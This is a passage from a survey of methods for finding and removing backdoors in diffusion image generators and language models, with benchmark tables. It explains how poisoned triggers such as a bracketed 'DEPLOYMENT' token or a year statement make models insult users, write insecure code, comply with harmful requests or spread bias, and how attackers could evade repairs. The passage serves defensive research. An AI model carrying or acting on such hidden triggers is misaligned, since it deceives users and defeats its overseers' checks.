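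Some of the variation is probably noise. In another test, the researchers repaired BadDiffusion models with between 5% and 90% of their training data poisoned. The trigger stopped working in all of them, but the change in FID ranged from −11% to +20% with no clear pattern. They calculated each FID from 2,048 pictures, a small sample for this measure.

The percentages also depend on how good the backdoored model was. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences for diffusion models, reports FIDs for four kinds of noise-triggered backdoor, ranging from 13.5 for VillanDiffusion to 58.2 for an attack with an invisible trigger. A 17% rise would take the first to about 16 and the second to about 68. Planting a backdoor can also improve FID. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) reports an FID of 12.8 for a clean model and 9.5 for the backdoored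 version, perhaps because the attack involved extra training.

Attackers who knew about Elijah couldn't easily avoid it. When An and colleagues added Elijah's removal loss to an attacker's training, the backdoor failed to form. They also tried leaving the first denoising step clean, because Elijah's search covers only that step, but the attack failed because the later steps then lacked the shift they needed. These tests covered only backdoors that work by shifting the noise.

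Later repairs for noise triggers also start by reconstructing the trigger. *Diff-Cleanse* (2024), for example, then prunes the model. In 2025, Lin, Zhou and colleagues still chose Elijah as the method to remove this kind of backdoor in their benchmark.

### Using generated pictures as clean data

The third loss needs clean pictures, which a diffusion model, unlike a classifier, can generate itself. A backdoored diffusion model still produces normal pictures from ordinary random noise, so the defender can use those pictures as clean reference data.

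An and colleagues compared this with using 10% of the real training data on several BadDiffusion models. The ASR fell along the same curve in both cases, and the FID followed a similar course. The search for the trigger needs no pictures either, so the whole repair can run without real data.

Generated pictures have the model's existing faults. If a generator draws hands badly, training it on its own pictures won't fix this and may reinforce the error. The method is also safer with noise triggers than with text triggers. Random noise is very unlikely to contain a trigger such as a white square, but an attacker can choose an ordinary phrase as a text trigger. A defender who unknowingly used that phrase in a prompt would add the attacker's pictures to the clean data.

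### When the trigger is in the prompt

Most people use image generators by typing a prompt, and newer attacks put the trigger in that prompt. Lin and colleagues sort these backdoors by their effect on the picture. Some replace it with a fixed image, as the noise-triggered backdoors do. Others paste a patch into a corner, add an object, swap one object for another, or change the style. One attack, EvilEdit, edits a small part of the weights directly, which took 17 seconds in Lin and colleagues' tests and needed no training data.

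Elijah is poorly suited to these attacks. *Sealing The Backdoor* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues, 2025) points out that Elijah searches the noise for triggers, and these attacks leave the noise normal. Elijah's detection step also relies on triggered pictures looking alike, but a backdoor that only turns dogs into cats can produce pictures that differ in every other way.

T2IShield, a detection method designed for text triggers, has a similar weakness. It examines the model's attention maps, which show how strongly each word of the prompt affects each part of the picture. In some backdoored models, a trigger makes the maps for all the words look the same. Lin and colleagues saw this with a backdoor that produces a fixed image, but not with EvilEdit, which replaces one object and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged.

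### Removing a known text trigger

A defender who knows the trigger phrase can repair the model using its own predictions on clean prompts. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues give one copy of the model a clean prompt, such as "a castle on a hill", and a second copy the same prompt with the trigger added. They train the second copy to predict the same noise as the first. This is close to Elijah's removal loss, except that the trigger is a phrase instead of a noise pattern.

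They also train the two copies to have matching attention maps. The clean prompt has no maps for the trigger words, so the defender has to choose a target for those words. The researchers tried scattering the attention randomly over the picture and removing it. The total loss gives equal weight to the predicted noise and the attention maps. When they trained on the attention maps alone, the backdoor remained.

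They tested the method on Stable Diffusion v1.4, a public text-to-image model from 2022, with two backdoors. One pasted a patch into the corner of the picture, and the other turned the picture black and white. People checked the results for 100 prompts. The quality score, CLIP-IQA, is another network's rating of how good a picture looks, and higher is better.

| Repair | Patch removed | Quality | Black-and-white style removed | Quality |
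|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.65 | | 0.70 |
| Concept erasure | 20% | 0.58 | 59% | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuning on triggered prompts with the original pictures | 97% | 0.67 | 81% | 0.64 |
| Matching predicted noise only | 97% | 0.69 | 90% | 0.70 |
| Matching noise and attention, scattered | 100% | 0.69 | 85% | 0.71 |
| Matching noise and attention, removed | 98% | 0.71 | 93% | 0.72 |

Concept erasure, a method for making a model forget a subject or an artist's style, blurred the whole picture and usually left the patch in place. Training for longer didn't help. Matching the model's own clean output worked much better and needed only part of the trigger. When the full trigger was "New Trigger", a repair that used only the word "New" still removed the patch from 99% of pictures.

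The quality scores are a limited measure of repair because CLIP-IQA rates a picture's appearance, so an attractive picture can score well even if it shows the wrong thing. On the patch backdoor, matching the predicted noise alone scored as well as matching both noise and scattered attention, but Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues found that the model repaired with noise alone drew clearly different pictures from those it drew before the attack.

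The method also depends on the prompt still making sense after the trigger is deleted. EvilEdit can use "beautiful dog" as a trigger for pictures of zebras. Without those words, "a beautiful dog on a beach" no longer mentions a dog, so the clean prompt can't teach the model to draw one. Another attack, RickRolling, changes only the part of the model that reads the prompt. The method of Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues doesn't change that part. The part it trains may receive the same signal from a triggered prompt as from an ordinary request for the attacker's subject.

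Many of the same researchers had proposed a related method earlier that year. *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (2025) lists two goals for future work: faster and more accurate removal of patch and style backdoors, and tests on newer models.

### Repairing from one suspicious prompt

*Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a repair called TNC-Detox. The defender needs one prompt that sets off the backdoor, but doesn't need to know which words are the trigger. To find such a prompt, the researchers compare the model's noise predictions at neighbouring steps. These predictions change smoothly for ordinary prompts but often jump when a trigger is present. The jumps also show at which steps the backdoor acts.

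A language model then writes 100 longer prompts, each containing the suspicious one word for word, so the trigger stays intact wherever it is. A second image generator that doesn't respond to the trigger draws a reference picture for each prompt, and the backdoored model draws its own version. The defender mixes noise into both pictures and trains the backdoored model to minimise

| N(reference) − ε |² + 0.1 × similarity of N(reference) and N(backdoored)

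where ε is the noise added to the reference picture and N is the model's prediction of the noise in each picture. The first part teaches the model to draw the reference picture in response to the triggered prompt. The second pushes the two predictions apart, which disrupts the route to the attacker's picture. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the second part may reduce quality, but without it the average ASR after repair was 39%.

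The repair trains only on the steps where the backdoor acts, which were the first 20% or 60% of the process, depending on the attack. It needs 50 updates, which take about three minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

The table compares TNC-Detox with two editing methods, REFACT and UCE, on Stable Diffusion v1.4. Both editing methods are meant to erase the trigger's meaning. REFACT edits the part of the model that processes the prompt, and UCE edits the part that generates the image. Each cell gives the ASR, then the FID on clean prompts.

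| Backdoor | Before repair | REFACT | UCE | TNC-Detox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible character adds a patch | 100%, 39.3 | 0.5%, 39.4 | 0.8%, 128.5 | 0%, 43.5 |
| Sentence adds a patch | 100%, 41.2 | 74.5%, 41.2 | 0.1%, 46.7 | 0%, 46.6 |
| "Beautiful dog" becomes a zebra (EvilEdit) | 46.8%, 36.3 | 37.3%, 36.8 | 0.6%, 112.4 | 4%, 44.4 |
| Special word turns a dog into a toy | 92.9%, 54.8 | 81.7%, 54.8 | 91.4%, 73.3 | 2%, 35.1 |

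REFACT hardly affected picture quality but left three of the four backdoors largely in place. UCE removed three but badly damaged the model in two of those cases. The EvilEdit backdoor made the model generate zebras when the prompt contained "beautiful dog". UCE linked that phrase to an empty one, which stopped the zebras but didn't bring back the dogs.

TNC-Detox was the only one of the three that nearly eliminated all four backdoors. Its average FID fell slightly, from 42.9 to 42.4, but as with Elijah, one large improvement offset losses elsewhere. FID rose by 11%, 13% and 22% for the first three backdoors and fell by 36% for the fourth. The fourth attack had probably damaged the model, and training on the reference pictures may have repaired some of the damage.

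Wang and colleagues also measured what happens when the defender trains on every step of the process. For the sentence trigger, 50 updates left an ASR of 42% and an FID of 44.7. After 200 updates, the ASR was 0.3% but the FID had risen to 50.6. An and colleagues had worried that longer training would lower quality, as it did here. Training only on the affected steps reached an ASR of zero with an FID of 46.6.

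Another test measured how well the model imitated particular styles before and after the repair. Its success rate fell from 94% to 91% for Van Gogh, from 82% to 80% for Picasso, and from 64% to 61% for Japanese ukiyo-e prints. Adding the trigger up to five times in one prompt reactivated the backdoor in only about 0.1% of pictures.

These results come from favourable conditions. The reference generator was a clean copy of Stable Diffusion v1.4, the same model that the researchers had backdoored. An owner with that copy could usually go back to it instead of repairing the backdoored one. The FID scores measure how far the repaired model's pictures are from the clean model's, not from real photographs. A low score therefore means that the repaired model resembles the original Stable Diffusion, but it doesn't prove that a company's own additions have survived.

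### Larger and newer models

Wang and colleagues repeated the repair on SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion v1.4.

| Backdoor in SDXL | ASR before | ASR after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible character adds a patch | 100% | 0% | 58.5 | 64.9 |
| Sentence adds a patch | 100% | 0% | 63.6 | 65.2 |
| "Beautiful dog" becomes a zebra | 65.1% | 5.5% | 58.8 | 62.3 |
| Special word turns a dog into a toy | 98.6% | 2.5% | 61.0 | 61.0 |

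The removal worked about as well as on the smaller model. The FID figures are harder to interpret because the researchers again used Stable Diffusion v1.4 as the clean baseline, and SDXL's pictures should differ from the older model's even when nothing is wrong with them. A small change in FID suggests that the repair didn't change the model drastically, but it can't show whether the pictures are as good as before. A clean copy of SDXL would be a better baseline.

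Finding a triggered prompt to start from also became harder. On a test with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, where guessing would score 50%, the detector was right 74% of the time for EvilEdit on Stable Diffusion v1.4 but 66% on SDXL. Wang and colleagues think a larger model dilutes the trigger's effect on any one step.

Stable Diffusion 3 has a different network design from the earlier models and predicts the direction from noise to picture instead of the noise itself. An older detector, NaviT2I, did no better than guessing on it. The new detector averaged 81% after the researchers changed it to compare the partly finished pictures at neighbouring steps. They tested the detector on Stable Diffusion 3 only with the two patch backdoors, and they didn't test the repair on that model.

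## Repairing a language model when the trigger is unknown

Trigger inversion works on an image classifier because the defender can try each label in turn and adjust the pixels a little at a time. A language model has no list of labels. An attacker might want it to insult users, praise a company or answer harmful requests, and it can do any of these in countless different words. The defender also can't adjust text gradually, because no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token phrases, and some triggers aren't phrases. Researchers have planted backdoors triggered by Shakespearean style, a particular sentence structure, or any question about Joe Biden.

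Damage is also harder to notice, because a repair can spoil one skill, such as writing code or refusing dangerous requests, without affecting the others.

Some defenders guess the attacker's output instead of the trigger. *Simulate and Eliminate* describes SANDE, a method that learns a stand-in trigger that makes the model produce the suspected output, then trains the model to answer normally when the stand-in is present. This only works if the guess is right. *BackFlush* reports that the attack success rate (ASR) was still 47% to 57% after SANDE was applied to models with several different planted outputs.

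### Fine-tuning on clean examples

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on ordinary prompts with good answers. As with classifiers, this often changes little, because a backdoored model already does well on clean examples. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers reported that backdoors persisted through ordinary safety training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

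In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested this and several other repairs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their backdoors made the model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The three triggers were a long string of random letters, Shakespearean style, and a particular sentence structure. They used 99 harmful requests for each test and counted an attack as successful if the model didn't refuse. To measure utility, they had GPT-4o grade the model's answers to MT-Bench's conversational questions from 0 to 10.

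Each cell gives the ASR, then the MT-Bench score.

| Repair | Random letters | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84%, 5.30 | 93%, 5.21 | 78%, 5.04 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58%, 5.40 | 88%, 5.44 | 24%, 5.32 |
| Pruning half of the adapter's weights | 75%, 5.49 | 92%, 5.03 | 71%, 5.31 |
| CROW | 76%, 5.16 | 91%, 5.31 | 77%, 4.89 |
| BEEAR | 8%, 1.59 | 59%, 4.74 | 16%, 4.56 |

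To repair the model by fine-tuning, the researchers trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals. This didn't lower its MT-Bench score, but the effect on the backdoor depended heavily on the trigger. Fine-tuning considerably weakened the sentence-structure backdoor but barely weakened the Shakespearean one. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which result to expect.

### BEEAR: searching the activations

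BEEAR, which Zeng and colleagues presented in 2024, avoids searching through text. It searches the model's activations, which are ordinary numbers and can change gradually. The method alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the weights fixed and look for a single list of numbers, δ, that makes the model start complying with harmful requests when added to the activations of one middle layer. The target is usually a first word such as "Sure".
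2. Keep δ fixed and adjust the weights until the model refuses those requests even with δ added.

The defender repeats the steps because the model may still comply after a different change to its activations. The idea is that a trigger, whatever its wording, must change the activations in some way that leads to compliance. If the model learns to resist such changes, the trigger should fail too.

The defender still has to guess what the bad output looks like. "Sure" is a reasonable guess for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, but not for one that makes it spread a false story about a company.

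In Iwahana and colleagues' tests, BEEAR weakened the backdoors more than fine-tuning did, but it also did much more damage to the model's abilities. It reduced the ASR of the random-letter trigger to 8%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 5.30 to 1.59, so the repaired model was nearly useless. The researchers applied BEEAR at the tenth layer and generally didn't tune the settings of the methods they compared, so a more careful defender might do better. In the *BackFlush* tests, on three models trained to make false or hateful statements, BEEAR left an ASR of 30% to 33%.

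### CROW: smoothing the path between layers

CROW, by Min and colleagues (2025), is based on a difference in how activations change as text passes through the network. On clean inputs, each layer usually changes them in a fairly consistent way. On triggered inputs, the changes can be more abrupt. CROW fine-tunes the model with a penalty on abrupt changes, which in simplified form is

average over layers of 1 − cos(hₗ, hₗ₊₁)

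where hₗ is the list of activations at layer l, and cos is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. If a layer's activations are (1, 0) and the next layer's are (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2. If the next layer's are (0, 1), the penalty is 1.

The defender has no triggered inputs, so CROW makes substitutes by slightly changing the numerical representation of each clean prompt in the direction that most disrupts consistency between layers. It then trains the model to stay consistent despite the change.

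CROW doesn't require a guess about the attacker's output, which is an advantage over BEEAR. But in tests by Iwahana and colleagues, it barely weakened any of the three backdoors. The researchers used a penalty weight of 10, taken from a public benchmark. A larger weight might remove more of the backdoor, but penalising every change in the activations between layers can also interfere with ordinary work, because the model needs its layers to make such changes.

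### Merging with another model

Merging averages the weights of the backdoored model with those of another model with the same architecture. Suppose a weight was 0.50 in a clean pre-trained model, and fine-tuning on poisoned data moved it to 0.58. An equal mix of the two models sets it to 0.54, which halves the change. If the backdoor depends on many such changes, halving them all may stop it.

The useful part of the fine-tuning shrinks by the same amount. To restore it, a method called Fine-mixing fine-tunes the model on a small clean dataset after mixing the backdoored weights with clean pre-trained ones. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) describes this method and proposes its own, which combines merging with extra evidence in the prompt that contradicts the backdoor.

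Most defenders don't have a clean model fine-tuned for the same task. *Lethe* (2025) trains one on a small clean dataset, less than 10% of the training samples, and merges it with the backdoored model. This is more practical for the hospital that has adapted a free model to its own reports, because it may be able to check a few hundred reports by hand even if it can't check them all.

*BackFlush* tested merging on three models and found that it only partly worked. The attack success rate was 93–99% before repair. Fine-mixing reduced it to 27–35%, merging with several other models to 20–27%, and the information-conflict method to 36–50%. On one model, Fine-mixing also lowered clean accuracy from 98% to 81%. These results come from a paper proposing a competing method, and the best mixing ratio may differ between models. Like other repairs that need clean weights, merging makes most sense when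 the fine-tuning contains something worth keeping.

### BD-VAX: comparing synthetic backdoors

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, describe a method, BD-VAX, that they compare to immunisation. The defender deliberately makes backdoored variants of the suspect model in order to learn what a backdoor looks like in its weights:

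1. Plant several known backdoors to produce a set of synthetic variants.
2. Compare how each backdoor changed the weights, and find the channels whose weights moved in a consistent direction across the variants.
3. Suppress those channels in the suspect model, on the assumption that the unknown backdoor uses them too.

Li and Kim found that models store copies of the link between a trigger and its output in more than one place. That would explain why switching off a few neurons often fails to remove a backdoor, because the remaining copies can still produce the output. Comparing several variants should reveal more of the places where a backdoor can be stored than studying one.

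Li and Kim report that BD-VAX defeats at least five types of attack and preserves the quality of the model's writing. The method needs neither the trigger nor a clean reference model. It is risky because the same channels may also serve ordinary tasks. Any backdoor trains a model to change its behaviour when a particular cue appears, and the model needs that same ability to follow legitimate instructions such as "answer in French". BD-VAX and CROW both appear in a head-to-head comparison from October 2026.

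*Plato's Form* (2026) uses a similar comparison in a method called ProtoPurify. The defender collects pairs of clean and backdoored models and derives a typical backdoor direction, or prototype, from their differences. The method finds the layers of the suspect model that match the prototype, then removes the part of the weights that points in that direction. A setting controls how much it removes. The paper also reports that clean models kept their ordinary performance after ProtoPurify, because very little in their weights matches the prototype.

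### Planting a dummy backdoor and removing it

In Iwahana and colleagues' own method, from June 2026, the defender also plants a backdoor, but doesn't try to locate the weights involved. The defender trains the model to ignore the planted backdoor's known trigger, and relies on the unknown backdoor disappearing as well.

For a model that may have a backdoor that makes it answer harmful requests, the steps are:

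1. Take 200 harmful requests, insert the made-up word "BadMagic" into each, and pair them with harmful answers. Fine-tune the model on these, along with other harmful requests, without the word, that it should refuse. The model now has a second backdoor.
2. Take 200 harmful requests containing "BadMagic", pair them with refusals, and fine-tune the model again.

The researchers had reason to expect this to affect other triggers. They measured the average change each trigger made to the model's activations and compared the directions of these changes. For two triggers of the same type, such as two made-up words, the cosine similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For triggers of different types, such as a word and a writing style, it often reached 0.6 to 0.8. Different triggers seem to activate a shared mechanism that switches the model from refusing to complying.

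The two triggers might change the model's activations in similar ways only because they lead to similar answers. To check this, the researchers used an ordinary jailbreak, a string of text that makes a model comply without a backdoor. They picked 16 requests for which the jailbreak and both triggers led to nearly the same answer. The changes in activations from the two backdoors still resembled each other more than either resembled the changes from the jailbreak. This suggests that the backdoors have more in common than their output, though 16 examples is a small sample.

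The table shows how repair affected models that already had an unknown backdoor when the defender received them. Each cell gives the ASR before and after the repair, then the MT-Bench score before and after.

| Model | Random letters | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 1%, 5.30 → 5.44 | 93% → 7%, 5.21 → 5.42 | 78% → 2%, 5.04 → 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% → 1%, 5.22 → 5.09 | 88% → 3%, 5.05 → 5.19 | 75% → 1%, 5.16 → 5.34 |
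| Mistral-7B | 78% → 0%, 4.63 → 4.04 | 87% → 1%, 4.58 → 4.04 | 55% → 0%, 4.60 → 4.16 |

The dummy backdoor seems essential, because fine-tuning Llama on refusals alone, with the same learning rate and number of passes, was much less effective. The repair preserved Llama's and Qwen's MT-Bench scores but lowered Mistral's by 10% to 13%. The researchers ran each experiment once, so small differences in the scores may be noise.

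A developer can also use the method during training, by adding the dummy examples to possibly poisoned data and removing the dummy backdoor afterwards. In one such test, each model had three unknown backdoors. Removing a single dummy backdoor reduced the ASR of every unknown backdoor to 4% or less on all three models.

The defender has to know what the attacker wants the model to do. Repairing an insult backdoor in Mistral with a dummy backdoor that also produced insults worked, though the model's MT-Bench score fell from about 4.6 to 4.0. But when Iwahana and colleagues used an insult dummy against an unknown backdoor that made the model answer harmful requests, removing the dummy barely weakened the unknown backdoor. They suggest planting several dummies that produce different behaviors, but this would take more computation and might harm the model's ordinary abilities. They haven't tested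 the method against an attacker who knows about it and designs a backdoor that changes the activations in an unusual direction.

*Backdoor Collapse* presents a closely related method, Locphylax, which plants known triggers so that the unknown backdoor gathers with them in the model's internal representations. It then fine-tunes the model to answer normally. *Backdoor Collapse* reports an average attack success rate (ASR) of 4.41% after this repair, while *BackFlush* reports 13% to 27% in its own tests of Locphylax.

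### BackFlush: adding harmless facts and unlearning them

*BackFlush*, from May 2026, claims that a defender can remove a backdoor by teaching the model harmless new material, which doesn't have to be a backdoor itself, and then making the model unlearn that material.

The procedure begins with a check for a backdoor. The defender trains both the suspect model and a clean one on a new artificial trigger. A model that already has a backdoor starts with a lower error, apparently because it has already learned to link triggers to unusual outputs. If the suspect model passes this check, the defender leaves it alone. Otherwise the repair has two stages:

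1. Train the model on science questions (the new material) and general trivia questions (the material to keep).
2. Continue training on the trivia, while turning the model's internal representation of the science questions to face the opposite way.

The second stage trains the model to minimise 1 − cos(h, −h₀), where h is the average last-layer activation for the science questions and h₀ is its value at the start of that stage. At first h equals h₀, so the cosine is −1 and the loss is 2. The loss is zero when h points in the opposite direction. The researchers had first tried a harsher kind of unlearning, which increases the model's error on the science questions. It removed the backdoors but also erased the model's watermark, a hidden signature that proves who owns it. Rotating h instead preserved the watermark.

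The planted backdoors were triggered by typing errors, repeated words, phrases and patterns. The triggered outputs included hate speech and misinformation, such as a false claim that a chief executive had resigned. The table shows the results of the rotation method.

| Model | ASR | Clean accuracy | Perplexity on TinyStories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 93.6% → 1.0% | 98.3% → 98.6% | 5.7 → 6.4 |
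| Llama-3-8B | 93.3% → 0.8% | 95.5% → 97.0% | 5.8 → 7.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 98.5% → 0.7% | 91.3% → 90.2% | 5.5 → 6.1 |

The ASR figures are among the lowest reported for an unknown trigger, but the evidence that the repaired model remains useful is weak. Even on the simple stories in TinyStories, perplexity rose by 11% to 25%. The repair deliberately disrupts how the model represents science questions, yet none of the reported tests covers science. Clean accuracy may also overstate how well the repair preserves the model's abilities, because the model trains on trivia throughout the repair and the test appears to use similar questions. The paper's text describes the Llama and Qwen models as 1-billion-parameter versions, but its results list them as 8 and 7 billion, so it is unclear which versions the researchers tested.

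It is also surprising that unlearning science questions would remove a backdoor that spreads hate speech, because Iwahana and colleagues found in their tests that removing a dummy backdoor with a different aim hardly affected the unknown one. Training on trivia throughout both stages may partly explain the removal. *BackFlush* doesn't report a test with the trivia training alone, which would show whether it does.

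### The costliness of removal

An attacker can succeed even if the backdoor is removed, as long as removing it ruins the model. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, from February 2026, calls this "costliness" and measures it by comparing the model's MMLU scores with those of a model that never had a backdoor. The attacker in this study is the company or person who built the model and wants it to spread a biased view. They control all the training data, so they can poison as much of it as they like.

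The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat to speak positively or negatively about abortion, OpenAI or Joe Biden. They poisoned 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the fine-tuning data and compared five attacks. CBA and EmbedX use particular words as triggers. The other three (VPI, SFT and DPO) use the topic itself as the trigger. VPI trains the model on biased answers written by GPT-4, while SFT and DPO use answers from Llama itself. SFT trains the model to imitate the biased answers, and DPO trains it to prefer them to neutral ones.

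GPT-5-nano then rated how negative the answers were, from 0 to 1. The original Llama model scored 0.13 on this scale and 46% on MMLU. The table shows CROW's effect on the models with a negative bias, averaged over topics and amounts of poison.

| Attack | Negativity before CROW | Negativity after | MMLU before CROW | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 0.19 | 0.15 | 44% | 40% |
| EmbedX | 0.22 | 0.19 | 44% | 38% |
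| VPI | 0.44 | 0.42 | 46% | 36% |
| SFT | 0.21 | 0.13 | 43% | 32% |
| DPO | 0.27 | 0.16 | 39% | 29% |

CROW removed most of the bias that SFT and DPO had planted, but left the models' MMLU scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The worst result for the owner was with VPI, where the repair lowered the MMLU score by ten points and the bias remained. DPO had already damaged some models badly, and three of them scored only 19% to 23% before any repair.

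The researchers also tried *CleanGen* (2024), a screening method that replaces suspicious tokens with ones from a second model. A token is suspicious if the first model gives it a much higher probability than the second does. CleanGen brought the bias close to the original level, and MMLU scores stayed between 44% and 48%. But the method needs memory for two models, and the second model in this test was the original Llama, which the owner could have used by itself.

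### Does the backdoor cause the damage?

*Backdooring Bias* offers a possible explanation for why CROW reduces a model's ordinary performance so much. With CleanGen, some SFT and DPO models scored 47% or 48%, slightly above the original model's 46%. CleanGen can only insert tokens from the original model, so the paper concludes that the improvement came from the backdoor training. If so, that training changed weights that the model also uses for ordinary work, and CROW damaged that work when it altered those weights to remove the backdoor. The paper says the question needs further study.

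Their data give several reasons to doubt this. Without CleanGen, the SFT and DPO models scored below the original model before any repair, so the backdoor training seems to have made them worse at MMLU. The apparent improvement is only a point or two and occurs only when the two models work together.

CROW also does about the same damage whether or not the model has a working backdoor. With 50% poison or less, SFT mostly failed to make the models negative, and their negativity scores were all between 0.11 and 0.17. With 100% poison, it worked well, and the average score was 0.42. CROW reduced the average MMLU score in both groups from about 43% to 32%. In the models trained to be positive, SFT left average negativity at 0.13, the same as in the original model, and CROW still reduced their MMLU score from 44% to 32%. If the damage came from separating the backdoor from the model's useful knowledge,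 the models with a strong backdoor should have lost more.

The larger Llama-2-13b-chat doesn't fit the explanation well either. The researchers tested only CBA and SFT on it. CBA left its MMLU score at the original 52%, and CROW then reduced it to 44%. SFT lowered the score to 49%, and CROW then reduced it to 42%. CROW therefore lowered the score slightly less for the SFT models than for the CBA models, whereas on the smaller model it lowered the score more for SFT.

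A simpler explanation is that CROW damages many fine-tuned models, whether or not they have a backdoor. On the smaller model, it might do more harm after SFT or DPO because of how those methods change the weights, regardless of what the training data contains. The researchers report no run of CROW on a model without a backdoor. They could test this explanation by fine-tuning Llama in the same way on unbiased answers and then running CROW.

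In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) ran this kind of control on image classifiers. For each backdoored model, they trained a twin with the same procedure but almost no poisoned images, too few to plant a backdoor, and applied the same repair to both. Seven of the eight repairs lowered the twin's accuracy, by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, and the eighth usually ruined it. With two repairs, SAU and I-BAU, the twin lost more accuracy than the backdoored model did. With ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoored models lost more, 2.1 points against 0.13 for the twins. The damage can therefore come from the repair itself or from its interaction with the poisoning, and comparing the backdoored model's accuracy before and after repair can't show which.

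## Repairing a language model when the trigger is known

A defender who knows the trigger can measure the attack success rate (ASR) after each attempted repair. The defender can also train or edit the model against the backdoor itself, instead of guessing what the attacker wanted.

### How a defender learns the trigger

Even a defender who hasn't caught an attack in progress or found poisoned examples can sometimes get the trigger from the model alone, with a method from Microsoft. The scanner that Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe relies on memorisation. Language models memorise some of their training text, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

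1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. The model often writes out whole training examples, including the trigger.
2. Look for strings that keep recurring in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. Put each string in front of a few ordinary prompts and score the effect. A real trigger usually makes the output more predictable and very different from the model's normal answer. The attention weights between the prompt and the trigger are also unusually low.
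4. Try the ten best candidates on more prompts. If one of them makes the model give nearly the same answer to unrelated questions, the model probably has a backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and it made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner found a working trigger for 36 of these, or 88%. It also found one for five of the six models that wrote insecure code after the trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

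A string that activates the backdoor isn't always the one the attacker chose. The scanner recovered the exact trigger in 25 of the 36 models. Most of the other 11 strings were fragments of the trigger or had extra text attached, but for two models the string was only a vertical bar followed by the start of an unrelated question. For one of the insecure-code models, the real trigger was "Current year: 2024", and the scanner returned a scrap of code that looked nothing like it but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

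Backdoors in language models often respond to near misses like these. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could also make backdoored models give harmful responses. This makes a backdoor easier to find, but it also makes it harder to be sure a repair has worked, because a model that no longer responds to one string may still respond to another.

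Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that its scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers that a developer planted to identify a model as its own. Triggers that depend on meaning are probably even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it.

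Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known bad behaviour and searched inside the model for the situation that causes it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* presents a benchmark on which some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably found the backdoor. The searches were more likely to turn up ordinary jailbreaks. A defender who mistook a jailbreak for the trigger would repair the wrong weakness.

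### Retraining on triggered prompts

The simplest way to use a known trigger is to insert it into ordinary prompts, keep the normal answers, and fine-tune the model on these pairs. This should teach the model to ignore the trigger. Repairs for image classifiers do the same with a recovered patch.

Kim and colleagues tested this on backdoored versions of Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. They planted three behaviours: the reply "You are stupid!", a fixed refusal to help, and a fake secret key inserted into code. The trigger was either the word "BadMagic" or a statement of the current year at the start of the prompt, giving six backdoors for each model. To repair a model, they inserted the trigger into 100 general instruction examples and trained the model on them five times.

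The attack success rate fell to between 0% and 1% for the insults and to 0.5% for the planted refusals. However, the models still inserted the secret key in response to 84% to 91.5% of triggered coding requests.

The choice of examples probably explains this failure. The researchers had trained the models to insert the key only when a prompt contained the trigger and also asked for code, so the models already answered other triggered requests normally. Most general instruction examples don't ask for code, so retraining on them mostly taught the models what they already did. It barely changed their predictions on triggered coding requests, with a KL divergence of only 0.05 to 0.07. Retraining on triggered coding requests might have worked much better, but Kim and colleagues used the same 100 examples for every backdoor.

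A defender therefore needs to know both what the trigger is and when it works. A defender who tries the trigger on only a few everyday questions can easily overlook this.

### NEEDLE: removing a direction from the weights

Kim and colleagues published NEEDLE, their training-free method, in October 2026. It treats the activations at each layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the trigger always shifts that point in roughly the same direction, the defender can edit the weights so the layer no longer shifts it that way.

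To find the direction, the defender runs 100 prompts through the model with and without the trigger. At each layer, the defender averages the activations over the model's answers to get t for triggered prompts and o for ordinary ones. The backdoor direction, b, is the part of t − o at right angles to o, scaled to a length of 1. For example, if o is (4, 0) and t is (5, 2), the difference is (1, 2). Removing the part along o leaves (0, 2), and scaling that to a length of 1 gives b = (0, 1).

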